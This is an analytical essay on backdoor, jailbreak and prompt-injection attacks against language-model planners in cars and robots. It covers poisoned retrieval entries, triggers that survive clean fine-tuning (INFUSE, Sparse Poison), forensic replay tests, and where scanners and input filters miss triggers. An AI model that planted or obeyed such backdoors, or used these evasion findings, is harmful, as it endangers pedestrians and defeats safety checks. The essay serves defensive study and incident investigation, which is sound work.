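Knowledge injection, the third attack in the BALD study by Jiao and colleagues, needs both a poisoned model and a poisoned database. During fine-tuning, the model learns to respond harmfully when a certain word appears in an example in its prompt. The attacker later adds an accurate description of a particular road scene, containing that word, to the retrieval database. When the car encounters a similar scene, the system retrieves the description, and the word triggers the backdoor.

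The entry contains no instruction and no false statement, so a person checking the database for errors would probably accept it. It also has almost no effect on a clean model. When the researchers put trigger words into the input of models that had been fine-tuned on clean data and used a database, accuracy changed by at most 1.7 percentage points on Highway-env and at most 4 on nuScenes.

For the attack to work, the system must retrieve the entry and the model must then respond to it. The overall success rate is roughly the product of the two probabilities:

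$$P(a^*) \approx P(t \in k)\cdot p_{\theta'}(a^* \mid s,u,o,k \ni t)$$

The results in the table are percentages. The last two columns show accuracy without the trigger for a model fine-tuned on clean data and for the poisoned model.

| Planner with a database | Attack success, Highway-env | Attack success, nuScenes | Clean model's accuracy, nuScenes | Poisoned model's accuracy, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
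| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 35.5 | 66 | 66 |
| LLaMA2 | 96.8 | 35.5 | 74 | 80 |
| PaLM2 | 95.2 | 35.5 | 84 | 72 |

On nuScenes the second factor was 100% for every model, so the 35.5% comes entirely from retrieval. All three models have the same figure because the same separate program, Sentence-BERT, chose the entries for each of them by sentence similarity. The abstract's claim of nearly 100% success across several datasets therefore holds on nuScenes only when the system has retrieved the entry.

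The two tests differed because of the scenes the researchers chose. On Highway-env, the entry described a rare scene, a car of a particular model and colour with its hazard lights on. On nuScenes, it described a more general object, a bin, and the system often fetched a different entry. An attacker can make retrieval more reliable by describing a rarer scene, but such a scene seldom occurs by chance, so the attacker may have to stage it.

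Without the trigger, the poisoned PaLM2 was 12 points less accurate than the clean version, a difference of about six answers if this test used the same 50 scenes. The other two poisoned models did at least as well as their clean versions.

Removing the malicious database entries would end the *AgentPoison* attack, because its models were clean, but in BALD's version the weights would remain poisoned. BALD's training does not tie the trigger to a fixed scene, and the attacker can add an entry for a different scene after the car is in use.

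Such an attack can fit more than one of the broad 2026 categories. As Respan describes them, OWASP's poisoning entry covers data used for retrieval, and its prompt injection entry covers retrieved content. A third entry covers weaknesses in the search itself, which can matter even when the retrieved text contains no instructions. BALD's attack has something in common with all three, so two auditors could correctly file it under different headings.

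### A bin, a sign and a voice

A roadside bin and a printed sign both change the observation from $o$ to $o'$, and an outsider can place either without touching the car. A clean model can read an order on a sign, but a bin gives no order. In BALD's scene attack, the harmful instruction was already in the model's weights, and the bin triggered it.

The scene would look the same in both cases, but in the database attack the bin only influenced which entry the system fetched, and the model responded to a word in that entry.

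An attack that uses text isn't always prompt injection, either. Wang, Liang and colleagues used graffiti as a trigger, and an attacker could train a model to respond to the words on a shop front, which a clean model would ignore. An attack is better classed as prompt injection if the words direct the action by their meaning, and as a backdoor if they matter only because of earlier training.

Someone who is not an attacker can trigger a backdoor. One person can poison a model and never visit the street where the car malfunctions, while a shopkeeper who knows nothing about the poisoning triggers the backdoor by putting out a bin. With a hostile sign, somebody always wrote the order, although the person who put the sign up may not have known what it would do.

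A bystander's spoken command is harder to classify because its class depends on how the robot handles sound. The bystander's words replace $u$ if the robot accepts every voice as its user's, but become part of $o$ if it can recognise its user and treats other speech as part of the surroundings. Huang and colleagues classify false voice commands as prompt injection, giving the example of an order to move left near a staircase. Under the 2026 OWASP wording that Respan reports, the same act would be direct injection, because the bystander has the same means of access as the user.

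It may not be a jailbreak, though. A bystander who tells an unguarded robot to move left has not overcome a refusal, because the robot would do the same for anyone. If the robot refuses a harmful order and the bystander rewords the order until it complies, that is a jailbreak by someone who has taken the user's place. If a microphone picks up the bystander's words in the middle of the owner's instruction, the speech recogniser may combine the two into one request. This case comes closest to meeting Willison's test, since the software has joined text from two people with different authority.

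### Backdoors that weaken a model's defences

BALD plants a particular harmful action, but training could also plant a general permission. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests as usual, except when the request contains a secret word. Then

$$p_{\theta'}(a^* \mid s,u,o,k) \approx 0, \qquad p_{\theta'}(a^* \mid s,u \oplus t,o,k) \gg 0$$

This is the pattern of a jailbreak, in which one version of the request fails and another succeeds. What distinguishes it is the clean model's response to the same word:

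$$p_\theta(a^* \mid s,u \oplus t,o,k) \approx 0$$

The person who speaks the trigger word is a user, as in a jailbreak, but the attack works only if someone has already changed the model's weights. Developers who called it only a jailbreak would try to improve the refusal training, when the problem is where the model came from.

Jiao and colleagues describe their scene attack as the reverse of alignment because it teaches a model when to misbehave, whereas safety training teaches it when to refuse. They avoided openly malicious language in the poisoned examples because it can damage a model's existing safeguards and so expose the attacker. A clumsily planted backdoor may therefore make a model comply with harmful requests all the time.

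A model that has lost its safety behaviour through fine-tuning has no trigger, so it has no backdoor in the usual sense, and a user who gets it to obey a plain request has not jailbroken it. According to Respan, the 2026 OWASP list puts both fine-tuning that strips out safety behaviour and fine-tuning that installs triggers under data and model poisoning. Safety behaviour can also be removed openly, as in Steinberg and Gal's control experiment, and nobody would call their edited Qwen3-VL backdoored.

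Training can also make a model obey text that it would otherwise ignore. Let $i$ be an instruction written in the scene and $a_i$ the action it orders. The attacker wants weights $\theta'$ for which

$$p_{\theta'}(a_i \mid s,u,o \oplus i,k) \gg p_\theta(a_i \mid s,u,o \oplus i,k)$$

for many different instructions. In BALD the harmful action was fixed during training. Here the attacker trains only the obedience and can choose the action later, by writing a new sign. The attack therefore needs a change to the weights and a change to the scene, and the label "prompt injection" describes only the change to the scene.

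Proving that someone did this deliberately would be difficult. Some robots and cars have to obey written text, so a developer may have good reasons to train a model to give text a lot of weight. Chepuri and Srivastava also found that clean models vary widely in how readily they obey injected orders. A high rate of obedience is therefore weak evidence of tampering without a clean copy of the same model for comparison.

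### Hidden remote access

In ordinary computer security, a backdoor is a concealed way into a machine. In 2025 security researchers reported one in the Unitree Go1, an older robot dog from the maker of the Go2. An undocumented remote-access service could let an outsider control the robot.

A backdoor in a robot's firmware, the software built into its hardware, has nothing to do with the model's training, and the robot would not need a language model to have one. An intruder with control of the robot can send motor commands directly, which changes $a$. Access to the robot's computer might also allow the intruder to edit the system prompt, add entries to the database or replace a model stored on the machine. An intruder who replaces the model could use the firmware backdoor to plant another in the weights. A news report that a robot "contains a backdoor" can refer to either kind, and retraining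 the model would not close a remote connection.

### Naming an attack by the access it needs

Since one label cannot describe a mixed attack, the name should list every kind of access that the attack needs. Write down each part of the system that somebody changed, whether $\theta$, $s$, $u$, $o$, $k$, the examples, the program or the final action. Then drop any change without which the attack would work just as well. If $C$ is the full set of changes, the name should include

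$$N = \{\,c \in C : P(a^* \mid C \setminus \{c\}) \ll P(a^* \mid C)\,\}$$

Here $C \setminus \{c\}$ means all the changes except $c$. In BALD's database attack, removing the poisoned weights makes the trigger word harmless, and removing the database entry keeps the word from reaching the model. The name therefore includes both: "poisoned weights plus a database entry". When a clean model reads a hostile sign, the name needs only one item, and the usual term, prompt injection, is enough.

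The rule needs one exception, for separate attacks that happen together. Suppose an attacker poisons a model to accelerate at a bin and also puts up a sign that makes any model accelerate. If each works alone, removing either one changes little, and $N$ is empty. Each attack should still have its own name, since an investigator who stopped after finding the sign would leave the poisoned model in service.

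| Attack | What has to change | Where the change or trigger comes from |
|---|---|---|
| BALD, trigger phrase | Weights and the planner's prompt | Model supplier, then an intruder in the running software |
| BALD, trigger scene | Weights and the scene | Model supplier, then anyone at the roadside, or chance |
| BALD, knowledge injection | Weights, database and the scene | Model supplier, then someone able to add entries, then a matching scene |
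| Contextual Backdoor Attack | Examples, request and the scene | Supplier of the examples, then the user's wording, then an object in view |
| Hostile sign | Scene | A stranger |
| Sign worded to defeat a refusal | Scene | A stranger, using a jailbreak's methods |
| Secret word that lifts refusals | Weights and the request | Model supplier, then a user who knows the word |
| Training to obey written text | Weights and the scene | Model supplier, then a stranger |
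| Hidden remote access | Firmware, then any other part | Manufacturer or intruder |

A list like this is more informative than a yes-or-no account of access. Jiao and colleagues mark knowledge injection as requiring no intrusion into the running system, but the attacker must still be able to add a database entry. That is easy if the database accepts public contributions, but could be as hard as breaking into the planner if the database is inside one company's cars.

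The list also separates the attacker's route from the safeguard that failed. A sign worded to defeat a refusal requires the same access as any other hostile sign, so the list alone would give both the same name. If tests show that the model refused the plain wording, an incident report should say so, because the developers then have two faults to repair: the model accepted a stranger's words as instructions, and it stopped refusing when the wording changed.

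## How long each attack lasts, and how to tell which one occurred

The part of the system that an attacker changes also determines how long the danger lasts and how many machines it affects. Poisoned weights remain dangerous after the trigger is gone, and so does every copy of them. If a carmaker installs one poisoned model in a thousand cars, the same trigger can affect all of them, and repairing one car leaves the others vulnerable.

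A jailbreak affects the model only while the attacker's request is in its input. *MemPoison* (2026), a study of attacks on the memory of software agents, describes jailbreaks as affecting only the current response. In a conversation the effect can last longer, because the model receives the earlier turns again each time it answers, but it ends when the robot clears the conversation. An attacker can still reuse the same wording later. Robey and colleagues found the requests that worked on the Go2 by testing them on OpenAI's service, so the wording did not depend on that particular robot and would probably work on other units with the same model and system prompt until the manufacturer changed the model or the prompt.

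A sign can affect every machine that reads it until somebody takes it down. Each sign that Burbano and colleagues designed works on many pictures, so one sign could mislead many passing cars. If the attacker removes it, an investigator has only the cars' recordings.

| Attack | What lasts | Machines within reach | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The poisoned weights | Every machine that runs a copy | Replacing the weights, and sometimes further training |
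| Jailbreak | The conversation, and separately the wording | The machine addressed, and any other on which someone repeats the request | Clearing the conversation; for the wording, a change to the model or system prompt |
| Sign | The sign | Every machine that reads it | Taking it down |
| Injected text that the machine saves | The stored entry | Every machine that uses the same store | Deleting the entry and anything the system derived from it |

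The pattern of incidents is therefore an early clue. If cars in different cities misbehave near the same kind of object, the likely cause is the weights they share, whereas if cars with different models misbehave at one junction, the cause is probably something at the junction. The pattern isn't conclusive, since a fleet with a poisoned model might encounter the trigger at only one junction.

### Text that a robot saves

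An injected instruction can outlast the sign that carried it if the robot stores what it read. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a single injection often ends when the input disappears, but a system can keep retrieving poisoned memory as "experience". Automatic summaries can make this worse by condensing the malicious text into something that looks like the robot's own conclusion.

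DiLu, a driving agent, stores reviewed accounts of its own drives. If a hostile sign influenced a decision and the review missed it, the stored account could lead to the same bad decision in similar scenes after the sign was gone. This is plausible, but the DiLu researchers did not test it. Similarly, a robot that names the rooms on its map from the notices on their doors will keep a false name after somebody corrects the notice.

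There is little direct evidence on memory attacks against robots, and only 2 of the 58 attacks in the survey's collection directly cover context and memory. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), another survey, warns that lasting poisoning of a robot's personalised memory can cause repeated unsafe behaviour. The measurements come from software agents. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested memory attacks on two such agents and found that they succeeded 50.46% of the time on average. The success rate rose the more aggressively an agent read and wrote its memory, and existing defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection.

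### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Buyers often fine-tune a downloaded model for their own tasks, so a poisoned model is likely to be trained further on clean data even if nobody suspects a backdoor. Whether this training removes the backdoor depends on how the attacker planted it.

Jiao and colleagues tested three remedies on their trigger phrase in Highway-env, starting from an attack success rate of 100%:

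- Adding random words and rewritten sentences to the data during the poisoned fine-tuning had no effect, and the rate stayed at 100%.
- Fine-tuning the poisoned model further on a small clean dataset cut the rate to 58%.
- Fine-tuning it on inputs that contained the trigger, with correct reasoning, cut the rate to 0%.

Accuracy on ordinary scenes was 100% throughout. The third remedy works only if the defender already knows the trigger, which the researchers consider very difficult for scene and database triggers. They did not test the remedies on those triggers.

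The best-known warning, *Sleeper Agents*, also dates from 2024. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors for writing vulnerable code survived safety training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), citing 2024 work, reports that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better without removing the behaviour. The 0% that Jiao and colleagues measured does not contradict this, because they trained and tested on one known trigger.

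A later paper, *Decontamination*, tested whether a wide range of ordinary backdoors in software agents survived further fine-tuning. Some disappeared, some partly survived, and some persisted.

Attackers can also plan for later fine-tuning. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, assumed an attacker who poisons a general-purpose vision-language-action model before its release and has no control over what users do next. When they fine-tuned the model for several jobs, the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements and read the robot's joint positions. Their attack, INFUSE, therefore poisons only the parts that change little and freezes the others.

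They then fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean data. The table gives the attack success rates after this fine-tuning, in per cent. π0.5 and SpatialVLA are open models of the same type as OpenVLA, and the real arm ran a version of OpenVLA.

| Attack | OpenVLA | π0.5 | SpatialVLA | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | 31.7 | 45.2 | 39.4 | 36.6 |
| INFUSE | 95.3 | 85.9 | 91.7 | 79.8 |

A simpler attack, which paired a fixed patch in the picture with a harmful action, fell to 7.8% on OpenVLA. The location of the poison seems to explain most of the difference. By the same measure, 42.2% of the attack's effect survived fine-tuning when the researchers poisoned all of OpenVLA, and 10.8% survived when they poisoned only the parts that change most. INFUSE remained at 90.4% even after a fifth of the model's components were reset.

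The attack had a smaller effect on the real arm than 79.8% suggests. The measure, which *BadVLA* introduced, only requires the arm to fail, and the arm often failed without the trigger too. The poisoned model completed 28.3% of its tasks without the trigger, compared with 29.3% for the clean model. With the trigger, the poisoned model completed about 5%.

Making a robot carry out a whole task of the attacker's choosing is harder, but a backdoor that does this can also survive clean training. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, poisoned 1% of the demonstrations for a version of OpenVLA so that whenever a trigger object was present, the arm picked it up and put it on a plate. In simulation, the attack succeeded 86.4% of the time before clean fine-tuning, 77.4% after 1,000 steps of it and 73.4% after 5,000. The model's success at ordinary tasks also fell over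 the 5,000 steps, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the drop in attack success probably reflects a general loss of ability.

Users therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a model has removed a backdoor. Further training also alters the evidence, so an investigator should copy the weights before anyone retrains the model.

### Repeating the event with one change

An investigator can tell the three classes of attack apart by replaying the event and changing one part at a time. The investigator first has to decide what counts as the harmful action, because a loose definition changes the result. In one simulated test in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, an earlier attack, GoBA, made the robot fail its instructed task 94.2% of the time but do what the attacker wanted only 35.6% of the time. On a real arm, the paper's own attack disrupted 72 of 80 tasks and reached the attacker's goal in 46. After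 an accident, the relevant action is usually the specific one that occurred, such as accelerating.

Let $A^*$ be the set of harmful actions, and let $r$ be the probability that the machine picks one of them:

$$r(\theta,u,o,k)=P(a\in A^* \mid \theta, s, u, o, k)$$

The investigator estimates $r$ by running the model $n$ times on the same input and dividing the number of harmful actions by $n$. A subscript 1 marks each part as it was during the incident, and a subscript 0 marks a neutral replacement. The system prompt $s$ stays the same unless somebody may have edited it, in which case it needs its own test. The effects of the weights, the request, the scene and the retrieved entries are

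$$\Delta_\theta = r(\theta_1,u_1,o_1,k_1)-r(\theta_0,u_1,o_1,k_1)$$
$$\Delta_u = r(\theta_1,u_1,o_1,k_1)-r(\theta_1,u_0,o_1,k_1)$$
$$\Delta_o = r(\theta_1,u_1,o_1,k_1)-r(\theta_1,u_1,o_0,k_1)$$
$$\Delta_k = r(\theta_1,u_1,o_1,k_1)-r(\theta_1,u_1,o_1,k_0)$$

The neutral weights $\theta_0$ come from a clean model of the same kind. The neutral scene $o_0$ is the recorded picture without the suspect object, and $k_0$ leaves out the suspect entry. For a suspected jailbreak, $u_0$ is a plain request for the same harmful action. If the model also complies with the plain request, there was no safeguard to bypass.

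A large $\Delta_\theta$ suggests a backdoor. A clean model usually responds to a jailbreak or a hostile sign in the same way as the attacked model, so $\Delta_\theta$ is small while $\Delta_u$ or $\Delta_o$ is large. The scene test alone cannot distinguish a backdoor from a hostile sign, because removing the trigger or the sign stops the attack in either case.

The system chooses which entries to retrieve based on the scene, so if the investigator removes an object and lets the search run again, the entries may change too. The result will then mix the effect of the missing object with the effect of the different entries. In the BALD database attack, the roadside object mattered only because it led the system to retrieve a poisoned entry. If the investigator keeps the logged entry fixed, removing the object should change little, while removing the entry should stop the harmful action. A second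 run with the search active then shows whether the object causes the system to retrieve the entry.

### A crossing with a sign and a bin

In the earlier example, a car accelerated at a crossing with people on it. Suppose its recording shows a printed sign and a roadside bin, the passenger made an ordinary request, and the car has no retrieval database. The possible causes are the weights, the sign and the bin. Each can be kept or replaced, which gives eight combinations. The table shows whether we would expect the car to accelerate in each combination under four possible explanations.

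| Weights | Sign | Bin | The sign misleads any model | The bin triggers a backdoor | Both, independently | A backdoor needs the sign and the bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Installed | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Installed | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Installed | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Clean | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
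| Clean | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Clean | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Clean | No | No | No | No | No | No |

An investigator who removes one thing at a time from the incident compares the first row with the second, third and fifth. This identifies the cause under the first two explanations. Under the third, the car accelerates whichever single thing the investigator removes, so it looks as if none of them matters or the model drives badly. Only the fourth row, with both objects gone, shows that the installed model is otherwise safe.

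Adding one thing at a time to a normal scene fails if the backdoor needs both the sign and the bin. Neither has any effect alone, so the investigator may wrongly rule out both.

Testing every combination avoids both mistakes. For the installed weights, let the first subscript of $r$ record whether the sign is present and the second whether the bin is, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then calculate

$$J = r_{11}-r_{10}-r_{01}+r_{00}$$

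In the idealised table, $J$ is 0 when only one of the objects matters, $-1$ when either one alone makes the car accelerate, and $1$ when the car accelerates only if both are present. Measured values fall in between because no attack succeeds every time.

The same applies when the two conditions are in different parts of the system. The BALD database attack requires both poisoned weights and a planted entry. Neither testing the entry on a clean model nor testing the installed model after somebody has deleted the entry reveals the attack.

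Complete testing of $m$ suspects requires $2^m$ combinations, so the number of runs grows quickly. At 60 runs per combination, the crossing needs 480 runs. Syeda and Elmahallawy's backdoor, which has three triggers and a word that switches it off, would need 16 combinations and 960 runs on the installed model alone. That is manageable for a planner that reads logged inputs, but slow for a physical arm.

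In the BALD tests, GPT-3.5 seldom accelerated when the boundary scenes changed the bin's colour or replaced it with a different object. An investigator who rebuilt the crossing without matching the original bin could therefore easily miss the backdoor. Even a full set of eight results cannot show that the weights are free of backdoors, because the model may respond to a trigger that was not at the crossing.

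### How many runs are enough

A small number of runs can make a dangerous model look safe. If the true rate is $r$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful action in $n$ runs is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$r_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without a harmful action | Highest plausible rate |
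|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A car that accelerated at 4.9% of crossings would still have a 5% chance of passing a 60-run test. Small experiments deserve less weight for the same reason. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, a real robot arm failed one of its four instructed tasks in all 20 trials with the trigger, but this result is compatible with a true completion rate of up to 14%.

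To compare two rates, such as those for the installed and clean weights, the investigator needs the margin of error on the difference. For $n_1$ and $n_0$ runs and estimated rates $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_0$, it is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat r_1(1-\hat r_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat r_0(1-\hat r_0)}{n_0}}$$

Each fine-tuning result in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* comes from 500 triggered episodes. The margin of error on the difference between 77.4% and 73.4% is about 5 points, so the extra 4,000 steps may have had no effect on the backdoor. The drop from 86.4% to 77.4% is unlikely to be due to chance.

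These formulas assume that the runs are independent, so the investigator should clear the conversation and any stored memory between them. Sixty runs on one picture measure the model's response to that picture only, and a different camera angle could give a different rate.

### Errors the model makes without an attack

Finding a hostile sign at the scene does not prove that it caused the accident, because the car might have made the same mistake anyway. Among the CHAI results given earlier, InternVL chose the dangerous action on 33.08% of new driving pictures without a sign and on 51.25% with one. The share of errors under attack that the sign accounts for is

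$$\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1}=\frac{51.25-33.08}{51.25}\approx 35\%$$

where $r_1$ is the error rate with the sign and $r_0$ the rate without it. The other 65% or so match the rate at which the model errs without help.

The calculation assumes that the sign never prevents an error. If it sometimes made the model stop when it would otherwise have driven on, it must have caused more of the errors than the formula shows, so 35% is the lower limit for these two rates. But each rate has a reported margin of about 15 points, and if the margins are independent they combine to about 22 points, which is more than the 18-point difference between the rates. The sign may therefore have had no effect on InternVL in this test.

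For GPT-4o on the same task, the rates were 2.08% and 81.92%, so by the formula about 97% of the errors are attributable to the sign. The same sign at the same junction could therefore be the almost certain cause of one car's accident and a doubtful cause of another's, which is a reason to measure $r_0$ on the model that was in the car.

### What the tests need, and where they fail

The tests depend on records that the machine has to make before anything goes wrong:

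- the camera images and other sensor readings the model received, at their original quality;
- the request and the earlier conversation, including the transcript of any speech;
- the full text of each retrieved entry, since somebody may edit or delete it later;
- the system prompt and the settings that control randomness;
- a copy of the weights, or at least a cryptographic hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

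A hash that matches the supplier's shows that nobody changed the weights after delivery, but it does not rule out a backdoor that was already in them. Scanning the weights before deployment might find a backdoor, but it does not show whether that backdoor caused a particular accident.

Logged inputs are enough to replay one decision. In a task of many steps, each movement changes what the camera sees next, so the recording no longer applies after the first action that differs from the original run. The investigator then needs a simulator or the physical machine.

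The clean reference model is the hardest item to obtain, because someone who downloaded a fine-tuned driving model may have no clean version of it. The owner can fine-tune a trusted base model on their own data as a substitute, but it will also differ from the installed model in ways unrelated to any backdoor. The unmodified base model is a poorer substitute, since models such as GPT-3.5 drove much worse before fine-tuning.

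The reference model may contain the same backdoor. In the scenario that Zhou and colleagues studied, the attacker corrupts the base model before its release, so a user's version and the official base would both be poisoned. $\Delta_\theta$ would be close to zero, and the backdoor would look like a problem with the scene. One warning sign would be an ordinary object, with no writing on it, that makes both models fail while a model from another supplier works correctly. The reference should therefore come from a separate source, even though it will match less exactly.

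The tests are further limited when the planner runs on another company's server. The investigator can vary the request and the scene but cannot copy the weights, and the company may have updated or withdrawn the model since the accident. Robey and colleagues could not be certain which model the Go2 used. Without the company's help, the investigator may be unable to measure $\Delta_\theta$, and it then remains hard to tell whether the scene triggered a backdoor or the model handles that scene badly.

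A single replay is very weak evidence because the model's outputs vary randomly. The poisoned GPT-3.5 planner failed to respond to its scene trigger 22% of the time on nuScenes, so one harmless replay would not rule out a backdoor. Burbano and colleagues ran their attacks several times but note that they cannot guarantee exact reproduction of their results because of this randomness. An investigator can only compare rates of harmful actions over repeated trials, and those rates are difficult to establish if the actions are rare or each trial puts a physical robot at risk.

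## Defences aimed at one class of attack

Most defences inspect one part of the system at one moment, so they catch only the attacks that change that part. For example, a scan of the weights before deployment can't find a hostile sign put up a year later. Huang and colleagues match each class of attack to a kind of defence: checks on the supply chain for backdoors, oversight of the planner's reasoning for jailbreaks, and validation of inputs for prompt injection. They conclude that no single defence can cover all three.

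The survey matches defences to attacks by reasoning about how the attacks work, without testing the defences against each other. Its claim that backdoor defences must act before or during the model's installation is too strict, because a filter on the input of a running planner stopped most of BALD's phrase attacks, though it reduced accuracy and speed.

### Records of origin and inspection of training data

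A provenance record lists who trained a model, from which base and on what data, and what each later party changed. It matters more for robots than for chatbots because a robot's builder combines parts from many suppliers. The weak points Huang and colleagues list are badly checked data, insecure software libraries, unverified training methods, and model-sharing sites that give no guarantee of origin. The record has to include every part that can steer the machine. In the TrojanRobot attack, the robot's own models were all clean, so a check on those models alone would have found nothing wrong.

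A record shows where a model came from but not whether it is safe. In BALD, the attacker is the supplier, who can sign a poisoned model as easily as a clean one. Records still help an owner choose suppliers who would be harmed if caught. If one machine misbehaves, records also help find others that run the same weights.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. One is malicious code hidden in a model file, which can run when somebody loads the file and which ordinary malware scanners look for. The other is a backdoor in the weights, which is a learned condition rather than code, so a clean malware scan doesn't rule it out.

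Inspecting the training data works better for some tasks than for others. In BALD's Highway-env data, the right answer is always the lane with the longest time to collision, so a short program could recompute every answer and flag the poisoned ones. The nuScenes data has no such rule, and GPT-4 wrote its reference answers. When Jiao and colleagues compared ten of them with the majority answer of three people, about 90% agreed. If clean data contains errors at a similar rate, a few per cent of poisoned examples would be hard to tell from ordinary mistakes.

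Inspecting the inputs also fails to reveal some triggers. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and 90 poisoned samples were enough for an average attack success rate of 91.43%. The paper concludes that statistical inspection of the data is largely ineffective because the attack needs so few samples, though a reviewer who read every answer might still notice the bad ones. If a robot's description of a street grows with the number of vehicles in it, heavy traffic could set off the backdoor without anybody staging a scene.

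All of this assumes that the inspector has the data. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has only the weights.

### Scanning a model for its trigger

Microsoft's scanner works from the weights alone. It assumes no knowledge of the trigger or of the planted behaviour, and it relies on three regularities that the researchers found in poisoned language models:

- The trigger captures the model's attention, the mechanism that decides which parts of the input influence the next word. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
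- A poisoned model memorises its poisoning examples strongly. Given only the formatting marks that normally surround a chat message, it tends to write out fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.
- Backdoors are imprecise. Part of the trigger, or a corrupted version, often sets them off.

The scanner first makes the model produce memorised text, then finds recurring fragments, scores each one against the three regularities, and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It runs the model without training it, so it needs little enough computation to use on many models.

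*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with a backdoor that produces one fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. On a harder task, where the trigger makes a model write various kinds of insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. By the formula used earlier for runs without a harmful action, the scanner could flag up to 21% of clean models and still be consistent with this result. If the true rate were 5% and a site hosted 1,000 models, 10 of them poisoned, the scan would flag about 9 poisoned models and about 50 clean ones. A flag would therefore justify further checks but would not prove that a model is poisoned.

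The scanner's fit to robots is uncertain. Microsoft had not tried it on multimodal models, which include the vision-language models behind many robots and cars. It also needs the model's files, so a carmaker that fine-tunes a model through another company's service can't use it. A loss of randomness may be hard to see in a planner that answers with nothing but a decision. For an output that takes the value $i$ with probability $p_i$, randomness is

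$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

A clean planner that gives one of two lanes a probability of 99% has an entropy $H$ of only 0.08 bits, so a trigger can't lower it much. The second regularity may fail too if the trigger is an object in a picture, because the model would have no trigger text to repeat.

Benchmarks for scanners are also biased towards text. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests on 125 language models in which the trigger is a random sentence and the planted behaviour is to output another set sentence. A harder version needs two triggers at once, one in the system prompt and one in the user's input. Neither version tests for a physical trigger that changes how a vehicle drives, such as a bin in the road that makes it accelerate.

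*ToxScreen* (2026) planted backdoors in six language models and then tried candidate words one after another. This method could recover single-word triggers wherever the backdoor had taken hold, but for triggers defined by meaning it recovered only the general class. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a backdoor planted on the name of one US president also responded to phrases naming two others, up to 97% of the time. For a driving model, this suggests that a scan might find "objects in the lane" without singling out the bin. That would be enough to reject the model, but it might not be enough to repair it by further training on the known trigger, the one remedy that removed BALD's phrase backdoor completely.

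*ToxScreen* also found unplanted inputs that produced the bad behaviour. These work like jailbreaks, and a careless scan would wrongly count them as evidence of tampering. Applying a cut-off to a measure of curvature removed most of these inputs and kept nearly all of the planted triggers.

Another method produces hints about a backdoor's trigger but not a working trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a published backdoored model based on Llama 2. The top-ranked group of prompts closely resembled the real trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor. The paper also tested a model that stops refusing requests when two lines of Shakespeare surround them. The method pointed to role play in an archaic voice, but again did not activate the backdoor. An owner could treat such a hint as a reason to distrust a model, but it would be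 weak evidence against a supplier.

A detector can instead monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers, trained on the internal states of backdoored models, detected when the model was about to misbehave. Their AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen normal one, was above 99%. Some of these detectors needed no knowledge of the trigger. However, the models were built in a laboratory. Rare errors also add up in a robot because it makes so many decisions. If a planner decides once a second, a detector that wrongly flags one decision in a thousand would interrupt it about every 17 minutes.

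Neither the scanner nor the detector is built for jailbreaks or prompt injection. A jailbreak or a sign carrying injected instructions works on a model without a backdoor, so there is no planted trigger to reconstruct.

### Removing unusual words and adding harmless examples

Jiao and colleagues tried two defences that change a poisoned planner's input but not its weights. The first, ONION, scores each word by how out of place it looks and deletes the highest-scoring words before the text reaches the model. The test probably used GPT-3.5 on nuScenes, because the figures without the defence match those for that setup. Accuracy is for scenes without a trigger, and all figures except the time are percentages.

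| Words removed | Phrase trigger: accuracy | Phrase trigger: attack success | Scene trigger: accuracy | Scene trigger: attack success | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 100 | 64 | 78 | 1× |
| 1 | 74 | 100 | 64 | 78 | 7.94× |
| 5 | 74 | 80 | 64 | 80 | 8.03× |
| 10 | 64 | 24 | 60 | 76 | 7.73× |

Removing ten words cut the phrase attack's success rate from 100% to 24%, but it also lowered accuracy by ten points, or five scenes out of 50. The scene attack's success rate barely changed, going from 78% to 80% and then to 76%, one scene either side of the original rate. "Bin" is an ordinary word in a description of a street, so it does not stand out as a word for the filter to delete.

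The delay is almost the same whether the filter deletes one word or ten, so it probably comes from scoring the text. The ratio will depend on the hardware, since the researchers ran the filter on their own machine and the planner through a company's service. Still, at this ratio, a planner that needed half a second would need about four seconds with the filter, and a car at 50 km/h covers some 55 metres in that time.

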